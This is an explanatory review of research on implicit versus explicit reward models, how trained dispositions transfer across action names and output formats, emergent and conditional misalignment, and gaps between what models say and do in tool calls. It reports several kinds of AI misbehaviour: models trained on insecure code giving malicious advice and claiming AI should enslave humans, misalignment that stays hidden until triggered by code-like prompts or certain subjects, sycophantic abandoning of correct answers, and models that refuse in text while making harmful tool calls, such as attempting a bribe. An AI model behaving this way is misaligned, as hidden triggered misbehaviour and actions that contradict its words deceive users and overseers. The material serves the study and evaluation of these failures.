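"Sure" means the same as "Yes", but its reward falls because the probabilities must sum to 1. It falls exactly as much as the reward for "Never", so the model doesn't rank either above the other. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting, the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50% however long it trains. Similarly, the robot with separate labels learned nothing about "left" from trying "right".

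With longer responses, a paraphrase can do worse than chance. The change in its reward is a sum over all pairs of one token a from the paraphrase and one token b from a training response. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two contexts (the text before each token) times a coefficient:

ρ = 1[a = b] − p(a | context of b) − p(b | context of a) + Σ p(v | context of a) p(v | context of b)

The first term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all tokens v. Contributions are added for the chosen response and subtracted for the rejected one.

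Suppose the chosen sentence is "The answer is yes", a paraphrase of it is "My reply is certainly", and after either opening the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "certainly" 0.3 and one other word 0.1. For "certainly" and "yes", ρ is 0 − 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.46 = −0.44. If both sentences ended in "yes", ρ would be 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.46 = 0.26. Training on the first sentence therefore lowers the reward for the last word of the second, and the effect is stronger the more similarly the network represents the two openings. By the same logic, a paraphrase of a rejected sentence can gain reward.

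### Tests on paraphrases, translations and new subjects

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained four small language models on 80 prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses agreed, for example "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed. This time they trained the whole network, including the hidden representations. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly, even for new prompts. When they replaced the responses with paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%.

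The choice of sentences may explain why accuracy fell so far below 50%. Both paraphrased agreements began with "My response would be", and two of the four rejected training sentences began with "My judgement". An implicit model that had learned to give lower scores to responses opening with "My" would have marked down both agreements. It would still be relying on tokens, but other paraphrases might have produced a less extreme result.

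A larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each trained three times. One set of reward models learned from 2,000 comparisons of chat responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, and another from 1,000 comparisons of maths solutions from RewardMATH. GPT-4.1 paraphrased and translated the UltraFeedback test responses. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

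| Test data | Chat training: explicit | Chat training: implicit | Maths training: explicit | Maths training: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench, maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
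| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After chat training, the explicit models did better on all four versions of UltraFeedback. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both kinds of model, 6.5 points for explicit and 6.7 for implicit. With translation, the explicit models fell 9 to 11 points and the implicit ones only about 3, even though French and Spanish responses share few tokens with English ones. The implicit models had less room to fall, since they started only 15 points above chance. Even so, these results support the token explanation less clearly than the controlled test does. Razin and colleagues also attribute the gap on the original test set to tokens, because its responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words.

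The results from the maths-trained models are stronger evidence. The explicit and implicit models both ranked about 97% of RewardMATH pairs correctly, but on maths problems from RewardBench, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models scored close to chance.

The implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed. After chat training, they scored 22 points higher on RewardBench maths, and they were better at code after either kind of training. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. A developer can't assume that the explicit form always generalizes better.

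In further tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, an explicit model that averaged the representations at every token behaved like the ordinary explicit model, so the difference doesn't come from reading only the end of the response. An implicit model without π_ref also behaved like the ordinary implicit one. Razin and colleagues then tested all six language models with a reward model that is prompted to judge whether a response is correct and whose score is the probability of answering "Yes". After chat training, it ranked 66.7% of paraphrased pairs correctly, close to the explicit models' 68.7%. A reward model can therefore use a token's probability as its score and still generalize to paraphrases, as long as the token isn't part of the response being judged.

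### Is generating harder than verifying?

A rival explanation is that implicit reward models must learn a harder task. Raising a response's implicit reward means raising its probability, so it might seem that the model must learn to write correct answers to recognize them. For many problems, finding an answer is much harder than checking one.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can identify correct answers without learning to generate them. Its reward for an answer depends on how much the answer's probability has changed from the original model's, not on how large that probability is. To score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one, the model need not raise the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). Suppose the original model generates a correct answer one time in a billion. With δ = 2β, the factor is about 7.4, so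 the trained model could identify every correct answer while generating a correct answer only about seven times in a billion.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 networks of ten points each. On 200 new networks, the implicit version ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit version 98.0%. The implicit version produced no correct routes when asked to write one for each network.

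The need to generate answers therefore can't be a general explanation for poor ranking. It could still help explain why policies trained with DPO sometimes perform worse than policies trained on an explicit reward, because a policy has to generate answers.

### Evidence from other reward models

Other comparisons also favour explicit reward models. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that the implicit form consistently did worse in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. *RMGAP* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences. On it, the implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B, a DPO-trained model, averaged 55.4, while an explicit reward model built on the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 64.7. The two were trained on different data, so this comparison is much less controlled.

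Hidden representations can also carry unwanted preferences into an explicit reward. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. They gave the reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every possible one-token answer. Models built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love". The difference remained when the researchers trained reward models on both families using the same data and method.

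Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models. They treated the change in log-probability from Gemma to Llama as an implicit reward, and weighted it by the tokens' average probability so that words neither model would use didn't dominate. "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" came second to last, above a formatting symbol. Both forms of reward can therefore contain a preference that was never in the comparisons. The representations that let an explicit reward model recognize a paraphrase also contain the original model's preferences.

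### Do the resulting policies have different dispositions?

There is little direct evidence on whether this choice affects the values a policy learns. Ranking accuracy measures how well an inferred reward orders responses, not how a policy is disposed to act. A clean test would train two policies with the same algorithm and KL penalty, one on an explicit reward and the other on an implicit reward. The available studies instead compare DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses, with methods that use an explicit reward model to score the policy's own new responses. Any difference they find could therefore come from the data or the penalty rather than the type of reward.

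He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, found that as DPO training moved a policy further from the original model, the policy kept getting better at ranking unseen pairs of responses. But the responses it wrote improved at first and then got worse, as measured by how often they beat the original model's. With GRPO and an explicit reward model, the reward and the quality of the responses rose together throughout the test. DPO did better while both policies were still close to the original model. The paper attributes the later decline to DPO's fixed set of responses. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that either method can produce the better policy, depending on which preferences the reward model and the policy cannot represent.

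The study of dispositions closest to this question is *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). They built 9,453 pairs of responses that took opposite sides on political and social topics, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer one side. When the chosen responses supported immigration, the average probability that the model's answers supported it rose by 0.53 with DPO and 0.15 with SimPO, and didn't change with PPO and an explicit reward model. DPO and SimPO both use an implicit reward, though SimPO has no reference model. Their results differed more from each other than SimPO's did from PPO's, so the form of the reward can't be the whole explanation. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and found larger shifts when they weakened it.

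The order of the methods also changed with the training data. When they trained on UltraFeedback, whose chosen and rejected responses rarely differ in stance, support on the topic of climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO, 0.27 with SimPO and 0.01 with DPO.

Safety tests don't show a consistent difference either. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) used DPO and PPO to train policies from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same comparisons, then counted how often the policies gave harmful information when asked for it.

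| Harmful prompts | Before training on comparisons | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 19.5% | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| New, from BeaverTails | 58.1% | 11.0% | 17.9% |
| New, from DataAdvisor | 91.3% | 2.4% | 2.0% |

Both methods made refusals much more common on the two sets of unfamiliar prompts, and neither method was better on both sets. The DPO policy produced longer answers than the other policy.

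There is better evidence that an implicit reward can change a disposition in a way its designers didn't intend. The comparison loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of two responses, so training can make both less likely as long as the rejected one falls by a larger factor. Suppose a model gives the preferred answer, "No", and the rejected answer, "Never", with probability 0.45 each. If training lowers "No" to 0.20 and "Never" to 0.01, the gap grows by β ln 20, as intended, but the combined probability of all other answers, including "Yes", rises from 0.10 to 0.79.

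*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports this effect. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In a test with unsafe requests, most pairs consisted of two refusals. DPO training on this data cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. An explicit reward model trained on two refusals would also learn only the difference between them, so it might not score complying below either one.

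Comparisons can also pass on a disposition that no response openly displays. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models gave up a correct answer when a user objected. DPO raised OLMo-3-7B's rate from 12% to 32%, although the training data contained no clear examples of this behaviour. In much of the data, the chosen responses came from a large model that often gave in to users, and the rejected ones from a small model that rarely did. Training on only those pairs produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%. Six related methods raised the rate at least as much as DPO.

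Blank and colleagues didn't test an explicit reward model, but one might well pass on the same habit, because it too can learn the reward that best explains such labels. That reward is the logarithm of how many times more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given response.

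## Does a trained disposition survive new action names or a new output format?

The trained maze agents failed when researchers shuffled their actuators, but they had no way to detect the change. A language model's prompt, by contrast, can state what each action name now means. A model that has learned to cooperate can then use the new names to keep cooperating, while one that has only learned to write a certain word will keep writing it whatever it now means.

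### A game with unfamiliar names

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The model's points come first in each pair:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
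| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Model defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always earns a player one more point than cooperating in that round, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. The prompt showed the points table and the previous round's moves without mentioning the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation or defection. In the prompt, "action1" meant cooperating and "action2" meant defecting.

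Tennant and colleagues compared several rewards, including these three:

- The selfish reward was the model's own points.
- The duty-based reward was −3 for defecting against a player who had cooperated in the previous round, and 0 for any other move.
- The welfare reward was the sum of both players' points.

The model also received −6 for writing anything other than one of the two names. Its opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move. After 1,000 training episodes, the selfish model defected nearly every time, the welfare model cooperated, and the duty-based model almost never defected against a cooperator. During training, the duty-based model also came to prefer cooperation in general, although its reward was 0 for either move against a player who had just defected.

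A selfish agent that planned ahead would cooperate with tit-for-tat, because steady cooperation earns 3 points a round and steady defection only 1. The selfish agent probably defected because training credited each move with only that round's points. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, point out that the standard PPO code in the library both studies used handles only contextual bandits, in which each choice has no effect on later ones.

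### Reversed, new and swapped names

Tennant and colleagues first reversed the names during training, using only the selfish reward, so that "action2" meant cooperate from the start. The model cooperated slightly more at the beginning but was defecting nearly 100% of the time by the end. The reward therefore determined where training ended, as the proof about renaming would lead us to expect. But the test can't show what the model learned, because a rule ("take the option with more points") and a habit ("write action1") would both produce this result.

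They then gave the trained models new names for the actions, "action3" for cooperate and "action4" for defect, and tested them on the prisoner's dilemma and four other games. The duty-based model almost always followed its norm in all five games, and it mostly defected against players who had just defected. The welfare model cooperated almost regardless of the game. In one game, two players who both choose "action3" get 1 point each and two who both choose "action4" get 4 each, so a model maximizing total points should often have chosen "action4". The welfare model had learned to choose cooperation, or whatever action stood in its place, rather than to maximize welfare.

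The model could also have matched the new names to the old ones by their order, since 3 comes before 4 just as 1 comes before 2. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge this. When they told the duty-based model only that it was playing a game and had to choose "action3" or "action4", with no points table, it usually chose "action3", although nothing in the prompt made that the cooperative option.

The third test brought back the trained names but swapped their meanings, and the points table in the prompt showed the swap. A model that followed the points would have switched names. The selfish model kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperate, so it looked very moral by the researchers' measures. The models trained with the duty-based and welfare rewards looked worse than before.

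Tennant and colleagues also rearranged the points table while using the new names. Together, these tests show which clues the selfish model followed:

| Test of the selfish model | Defect according to the points | Defect according to the name or number order | Defect according to the place in the table | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names | action4 | action4 | action4 | action4 |
| Swapped meanings | action1 | action2 | action1 | action2 |
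| New names, rows and columns reversed | action4 | action4 | action3 | action3 |

In the first row all the clues agree, so the model's success is little evidence of which one it used. In the other two rows a superficial clue conflicts with the points, and the model followed the superficial clue. It was not simply choosing the last row, because reversing only the rows also puts "action3" last and made little difference.

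Some results look more like a general disposition. The models made similar choices when the prompt used sentences instead of a points table. When it described two flatmates deciding whether to clean, the choices became more random but still leaned toward those training had favored. But cleaning was "action3" and waiting was "action4", so the order of the numbers could also explain this leaning. *MoralReason* (2025) objects more broadly that the training and test games are too similar to prove generalization.

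A better experiment would randomize the action names and the order of the table for every training prompt, then test the model on names with no natural order. Tennant and colleagues randomized only the order in which a sentence listed the options. They tried other names during training, including A and B, 0 and 1, and random strings, but kept "action1" and "action2" because these gave the most stable results.

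### Letters that decide where learning starts

Action names can also make a model favour one action before it receives any reward. Garcia Segura and colleagues used the same language model and the same points for the prisoner's dilemma, but labelled the moves with capital letters. They tried all 325 pairs of letters and selected three that gave different starting policies. The table shows how likely the untrained model was to cooperate.

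| Letters for cooperate and defect | First round | After both cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and K | 60% | 89% | 68% |
| N and Y | 68% | 38% | 77% |
| I and X | 12% | 21% | 24% |

These differences had little effect on the outcome of training. Each of the three models played against a "shaper", a second model that learns to exploit the way its opponent learns. Against all three, the shaper ended with at least 3.95 of a possible 4 points per round, while its opponents ended with less than 0.1. This fits the first view, that an encoding changes how a model behaves at the start of training but not at the end.

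In the game of Chicken, the letters did change where learning ended. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 2 points, and if both go straight, each gets −5. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Each driver's best move is the opposite of the other's, so the two stable outcomes are those in which only one driver swerves.

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two ordinary learners on this game and gave Player 1 a running count of earlier outcomes. When both players used S for swerve and G for go straight, Player 1 learned to go straight and Player 2 to swerve in four of five runs. When Player 2 used N and M instead, these roles were reversed in all five runs. The points and Player 1's letters were the same in both cases. Changing Player 2's letters changed both players' habits because the reward allowed two stable outcomes, and the starting policies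 determined which one the players reached.

The order of the options had an even larger effect on the starting policies. When the prompt listed them in reverse, both players initially chose the same move (cooperate, heads or swerve, depending on the game) about 99% of the time, and in some runs they never learned anything else. The researchers had to add an entropy bonus, calculated over only the two legal letters, to make the players explore.

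### Which games teach something that transfers

A situation that doesn't look like a game is a harder test than new action names. *Pedagogical Games* (2026) reports that training a language model on purely numerical games, with no moral language, reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. This worked with repeated public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to give to a shared pot that benefits everyone, but not with pairwise games of reciprocity, the family that includes the prisoner's dilemma. The complexity of the game also had to suit the model's abilities.

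This is better evidence of a transferable disposition than success with "action3" and "action4", because number order and table position can't easily explain fewer harmful actions in an unrelated setting. It also suggests that the game Tennant and colleagues chose is poorly suited to teaching such a disposition. But the comparison uses different games, so it doesn't show whether the pairwise games failed because the models had learned habits tied to particular names.

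### Bad advice and insecure code

Researchers have studied changes of format mostly with harmful training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned a model to write computer code with security flaws. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice and claiming that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Researchers usually test for it by asking the model eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and having another language model judge the answers.

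In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, compared with 6% for earlier models trained on insecure code. A reader of the paper's LessWrong version suggested that the difference arises because the advice data resemble the test. In both, someone asks in plain English what to do, whereas a model trained on code has to carry its behaviour over from code to English.

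Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also found that insecure code had a weaker effect than bad advice in eight other areas. They explain this differently, saying that they generated the advice and the code by different methods, and that the models trained on code often answered questions with more code, which their judge didn't count as misaligned.

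### The same content in another format

To test the effect of format directly, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote harmful text as code. One example is the false medical advice that a new exercise routine disqualifies a person from donating blood for at least six months. The code version puts this rule in a program with fields for exercise, dietary supplements and the number of weeks since starting. The researchers also rewrote a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, which earlier work had found to cause emergent misalignment. In the code version, the model writes a function that returns a sentence saying it likes out-of-tune recorder solos, instead of telling the user directly.

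Changing the format roughly halved the misalignment rate, with an average fall of 52.5% and some fall in every model and dataset that Li and colleagues tested. They rewrote the medical and aesthetic data from advice or chat into code, and rewrote the insecure code as advice. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of the second change. According to the introduction, advice causes more misalignment than code, so rewriting code as advice should have raised the rate. But a caption describes falls from advice to code "and vice versa", which suggests that the rate fell in both directions.

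If advice causes more misalignment whichever version came first, its similarity to the test questions is a good explanation. If rewriting always weakens the effect, the rewriting itself may have damaged the data. The content also differed slightly between versions. In one coding example, a program checks web addresses against a pattern that is too loose and could let a hostile address through. The code version includes this flaw without comment, but in the advice version the assistant recommends the loose pattern and adds that tightening it would be "unnecessary fussiness". Because the assistant openly defends the mistake, the advice version could teach the model something extra.

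Li and colleagues also asked whether they could predict harmful answers before fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Let h be the original model's activations for a test prompt and μ its average activations for the training prompts. Their measure of distance is:

distance = 1 − (h · μ) / (|h| |μ|)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. Li and colleagues measured it for 822 prompts from real users that a model could answer harmfully, and had GPT-5.4 score the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for worse answers. Prompts closer to the training data produced worse answers. The rank correlation between distance and score averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that scores always fell as distance increased.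 For models without the harmful fine-tuning, the average was −0.07.

The correlation of −0.73 was computed on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which usually gives a stronger correlation than single prompts would. Li and colleagues also report the layer that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same pattern. In the advice datasets, but not in insecure code, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which may leave more room for a harmful answer.

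Distance was a poor predictor of harm scores when only the form of a prompt changed. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight standard questions, which barely affects the meaning. The range of harm scores for a single question then averaged 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. The correlations between distance and these changes were only −0.12 to −0.06, compared with 0.53 to 0.75 for a direction fitted to the models' scores on other prompts. So it is uncertain whether distance explains the effect of rewriting advice as code, even though it predicts which ordinary prompts will produce harmful answers.

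### One misalignment direction or several

If all emergent misalignment had one internal cause, format might affect only how easily that cause becomes active. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported evidence for a common cause. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from the average activations of each misaligned model and found that models trained on different datasets had similar directions, with most cosine similarities above 0.8.

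Li and colleagues answer that those datasets all consisted of advice. They repeated the comparison with other formats:

| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
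| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The Qwen results are the most informative. The directions for two unrelated subjects in a conversational format had a similarity of 0.80, while those for the same medical content in two formats had a similarity of only 0.46. Format therefore affected the direction more than subject did in this comparison.

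Li and colleagues then removed directions from the activations of an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. For a direction d of length 1, this means replacing the activations h with h − (h · d)d. Without removal, the model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

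Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They found one feature, which they call a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined, including those trained on insecure code. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

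Both findings can be partly true. Suppose one model's direction is (1, 3, 0) and another's is (1, 0, 3), where the first number is a harmful feature and the others reflect format. Their cosine similarity is only 1/10, even though they share the harmful feature. An autoencoder can separate the harmful feature from the format changes, which an average over activations can mix together. But this example doesn't explain why misalignment rose to 15.28%. Removing the second direction from the first reduces the harmful feature from 1 to 0.9, so misalignment should have fallen slightly.

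Li and colleagues also reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code to the original models instructed to be evil. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the instructed ones. The −0.08 average is misleading because the correlation was −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma. In Olmo, the instruction produced about the same pattern as fine-tuning.

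### Misalignment that returns with code-like prompts

A model can rarely give misaligned answers to ordinary questions and still behave harmfully elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. They asked the models the eight standard questions, first in the usual way and then with an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string (a piece of text inside a program). The table shows the rate of misaligned answers.

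| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, usual format | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, usual format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested only the usual format would conclude that mixing in harmless chat had almost solved the problem. *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk by Owain Evans, reports a similar effect without the mixing. Models trained on insecure code were more misaligned when questions came in a template that resembled the training prompts.

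Mixing probably has this effect because the harmless chat examples favor a model that behaves badly only around code over one that behaves badly everywhere. If all the training data are insecure code, both models fit them equally well. Similarly, the coin in CoinRun was always beside the wall during training, so running to the end worked as well as going to the coin. Training levels with the coin elsewhere would have counted against running to the end.

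The cue can also be a subject rather than a format. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the message mentioned boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The fish and non-fish recipes had the same format, so the subject alone was enough to trigger the misaligned answers.

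Wording can even matter more than meaning. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model connects the behaviour with the instruction and doesn't adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that teach a model to answer as Hitler when a question asks for a distinctive reply format. They trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without an instruction, most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, even in the distinctive format, but they did so almost every time when given the training instruction. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has similar wording but the opposite meaning. The selfish model similarly kept writing "action2" after the meaning of that name had changed.

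### What a model learned and when it shows

The format results have two possible explanations. Rewriting advice as code may teach the model a weaker or different disposition. Or the model may learn the same disposition from both but show it mainly in prompts that resemble its training data. To separate these, an experimenter would train one model on advice and another on the same content as code, then test both models in both formats. These invented rates show what each explanation predicts:

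| Explanation | Advice-trained, advice test | Advice-trained, code test | Code-trained, advice test | Code-trained, code test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format changes when it shows | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Format changes what is learned | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |

Li and colleagues used the standard questions, which correspond to the advice test. Both explanations predict 40% and 10% there, so the fall in misalignment can't distinguish them. The results of the full experiment would probably fall somewhere in between. Write AC for the rate of the advice-trained model on the code test, and so on. Two numbers then separate the effects:

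effect of the training format = ½[(AA + AC) − (CA + CC)]

effect of matching formats = ½[(AA + CC) − (AC + CA)]

With the invented rates, the first explanation gives 0 and 30 percentage points, and the second gives 30 and 0.

The Python results favour the first explanation, at least for mixed training data, because models that seemed almost harmless in ordinary chat still had a strong tendency to give harmful answers when code was involved. The similarity of only 0.46 between the activations of the two medical models favours the second, because it suggests that the change of format also altered the model's internal processing. But two models with different activations could still behave alike.

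The judge would have to recognize harmful content in code as well as in prose, or the code-trained model would look safer than it is. A single misalignment rate would also not show which kinds of harmful behaviour a model has. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates could behave quite differently. For 12 of their 13 datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers. The format experiment needs such a control for each format, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of training on code or advice at all.

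Another test is to train the harmful behaviour away in one format and look for it in the other. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment after training on insecure code, but they tested with ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples, after which it gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in the Python format. Chat training had removed most of the misalignment in that format too, which suggests that the two formats shared much of what the model had learned. When the researchers instead mixed chat with insecure code from the start, 22.3% of answers in the Python format were still misaligned, although chat made up 80% of the data. The order of training seems to matter, but the model may also have forgotten some of its earlier training. A control model trained on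 unrelated text after the insecure code would show how much of the drop was due to forgetting.

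## Do tool calls and text show the same values?

A tool call is another output format, like the Python strings in the previous section, but software executes it. A model can therefore refuse a request in text and still carry it out through a tool call in the same response. Several studies from 2026 compare the dispositions models show in text and in tool calls.

### How a tool reaches the model

In the common tool-calling standards, a model sees only a tool's name, its description and a schema for its arguments, as Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, explain. It doesn't see the program behind them. For the robot at the obstacle, an engineer might supply:

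- name: `steer`
- description: "Steers around an obstacle on the chosen side."
- arguments: `side` ("left", "right" or "none") and `offset_cm` (a whole number)

Software puts this text into the prompt along with the user's request, and the model generates tokens as usual. If some of those tokens form a call, such as `steer(side="left", offset_cm=100)`, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. The model then continues from there.

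A response that contains some text t followed by a call c has the probability:

P(t, c | prompt) = P(t | prompt) × P(c | prompt, t)

A refusal in the text t prevents the call only if training has made the call unlikely after refusals. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in words 90% of the time, makes the call anyway after 10% of those refusals, and always makes it when it doesn't refuse. It then makes the harmful call 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 19% of the time, although someone who read only the text would expect 10%.

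*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, October 2026) tested 30 models on 108 harmful workplace requests in five languages, such as hiding all female applicants from a recruiter. In 8.57% of the 16,822 cases where a model made a substantive tool call, the model made a harmful call but also refused or raised an ethical objection. Qwen3-14B, for example, attempted a bribe while objecting that bribery was illegal. When the researchers replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69% of these cases changed something in it.

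The rate varied widely between models. Half of Llama-4-Scout's 272 cases were of this kind, while GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no substantive calls. The average rate is uncertain because a language model labelled the cases. After correcting for its errors on 83 cases that a person had checked, the researchers estimated a rate of 12.9%, with a 95% interval from 4.9% to 24.1%.

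### Six models in February 2026

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, ran a more detailed comparison. Each of six models worked as an assistant in six regulated settings, such as a clinical trial or a law firm, with four or five mock tools that returned invented records. Simulated users asked for protected data, either directly or with a trick such as a false claim of authority. An interaction counted as safe if the model attempted no forbidden tool call, regardless of what it wrote. Fixed rules checked the calls, so these scores didn't depend on a judge model.

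The table shows the results with a neutral system prompt, based on about 756 interactions per model.

| Model | Safe, all interactions | Made no call | Safe, if it made at least one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 74% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 22% | 11% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 14% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 7% | 14% |

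An interaction without calls is automatically safe. If n is the share without calls and c is the safe rate among the rest, the overall safe rate is:

safe = n + (1 − n)c

For Claude, this is 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.24, or 80%. With each model's c unchanged, Claude's safe rate would have been 29% if it had made calls as often as DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's would have been 78% if it had made them as rarely as Claude. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore attribute most of the gap between models to how readily they use tools, not to how well they tell permitted calls from forbidden ones.

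That interpretation may be too harsh on Claude, because declining to call a tool can itself be a refusal. Counting only interactions with a tool call excludes every case in which a model recognized the problem at once. The scoring also lowers the figures in the last column, because in four of the six fields it treated any call to a tool that reads sensitive data as forbidden, whatever the arguments. The rules still allowed most legitimate work, flagging only 3.8% of interactions in which users asked for permitted data.

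Harmless tasks can show whether a model avoids harmful actions specifically or is just reluctant to use tools. Bonás and colleagues matched 11 harmful requests in *Lumen-bench* with harmless tasks that needed the same operations. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 of its harmless trials and took no harmful action in the matching harmful-request trials, so its safe record didn't come from avoiding tools. Across all 30 models, the rate of harmful action was 9.5%, or 9.9% counting only pairs in which the model had completed the harmless task.

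### Prompts that stress safety or encourage tool use

Cartagena and Teixeira also added one of two passages to the system prompt. In the safety passage, they asked the model to check that an action was authorized before calling a tool. In the other, they encouraged it to call tools proactively.

| Model | Neutral | Safety passage | Tool-use passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
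| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

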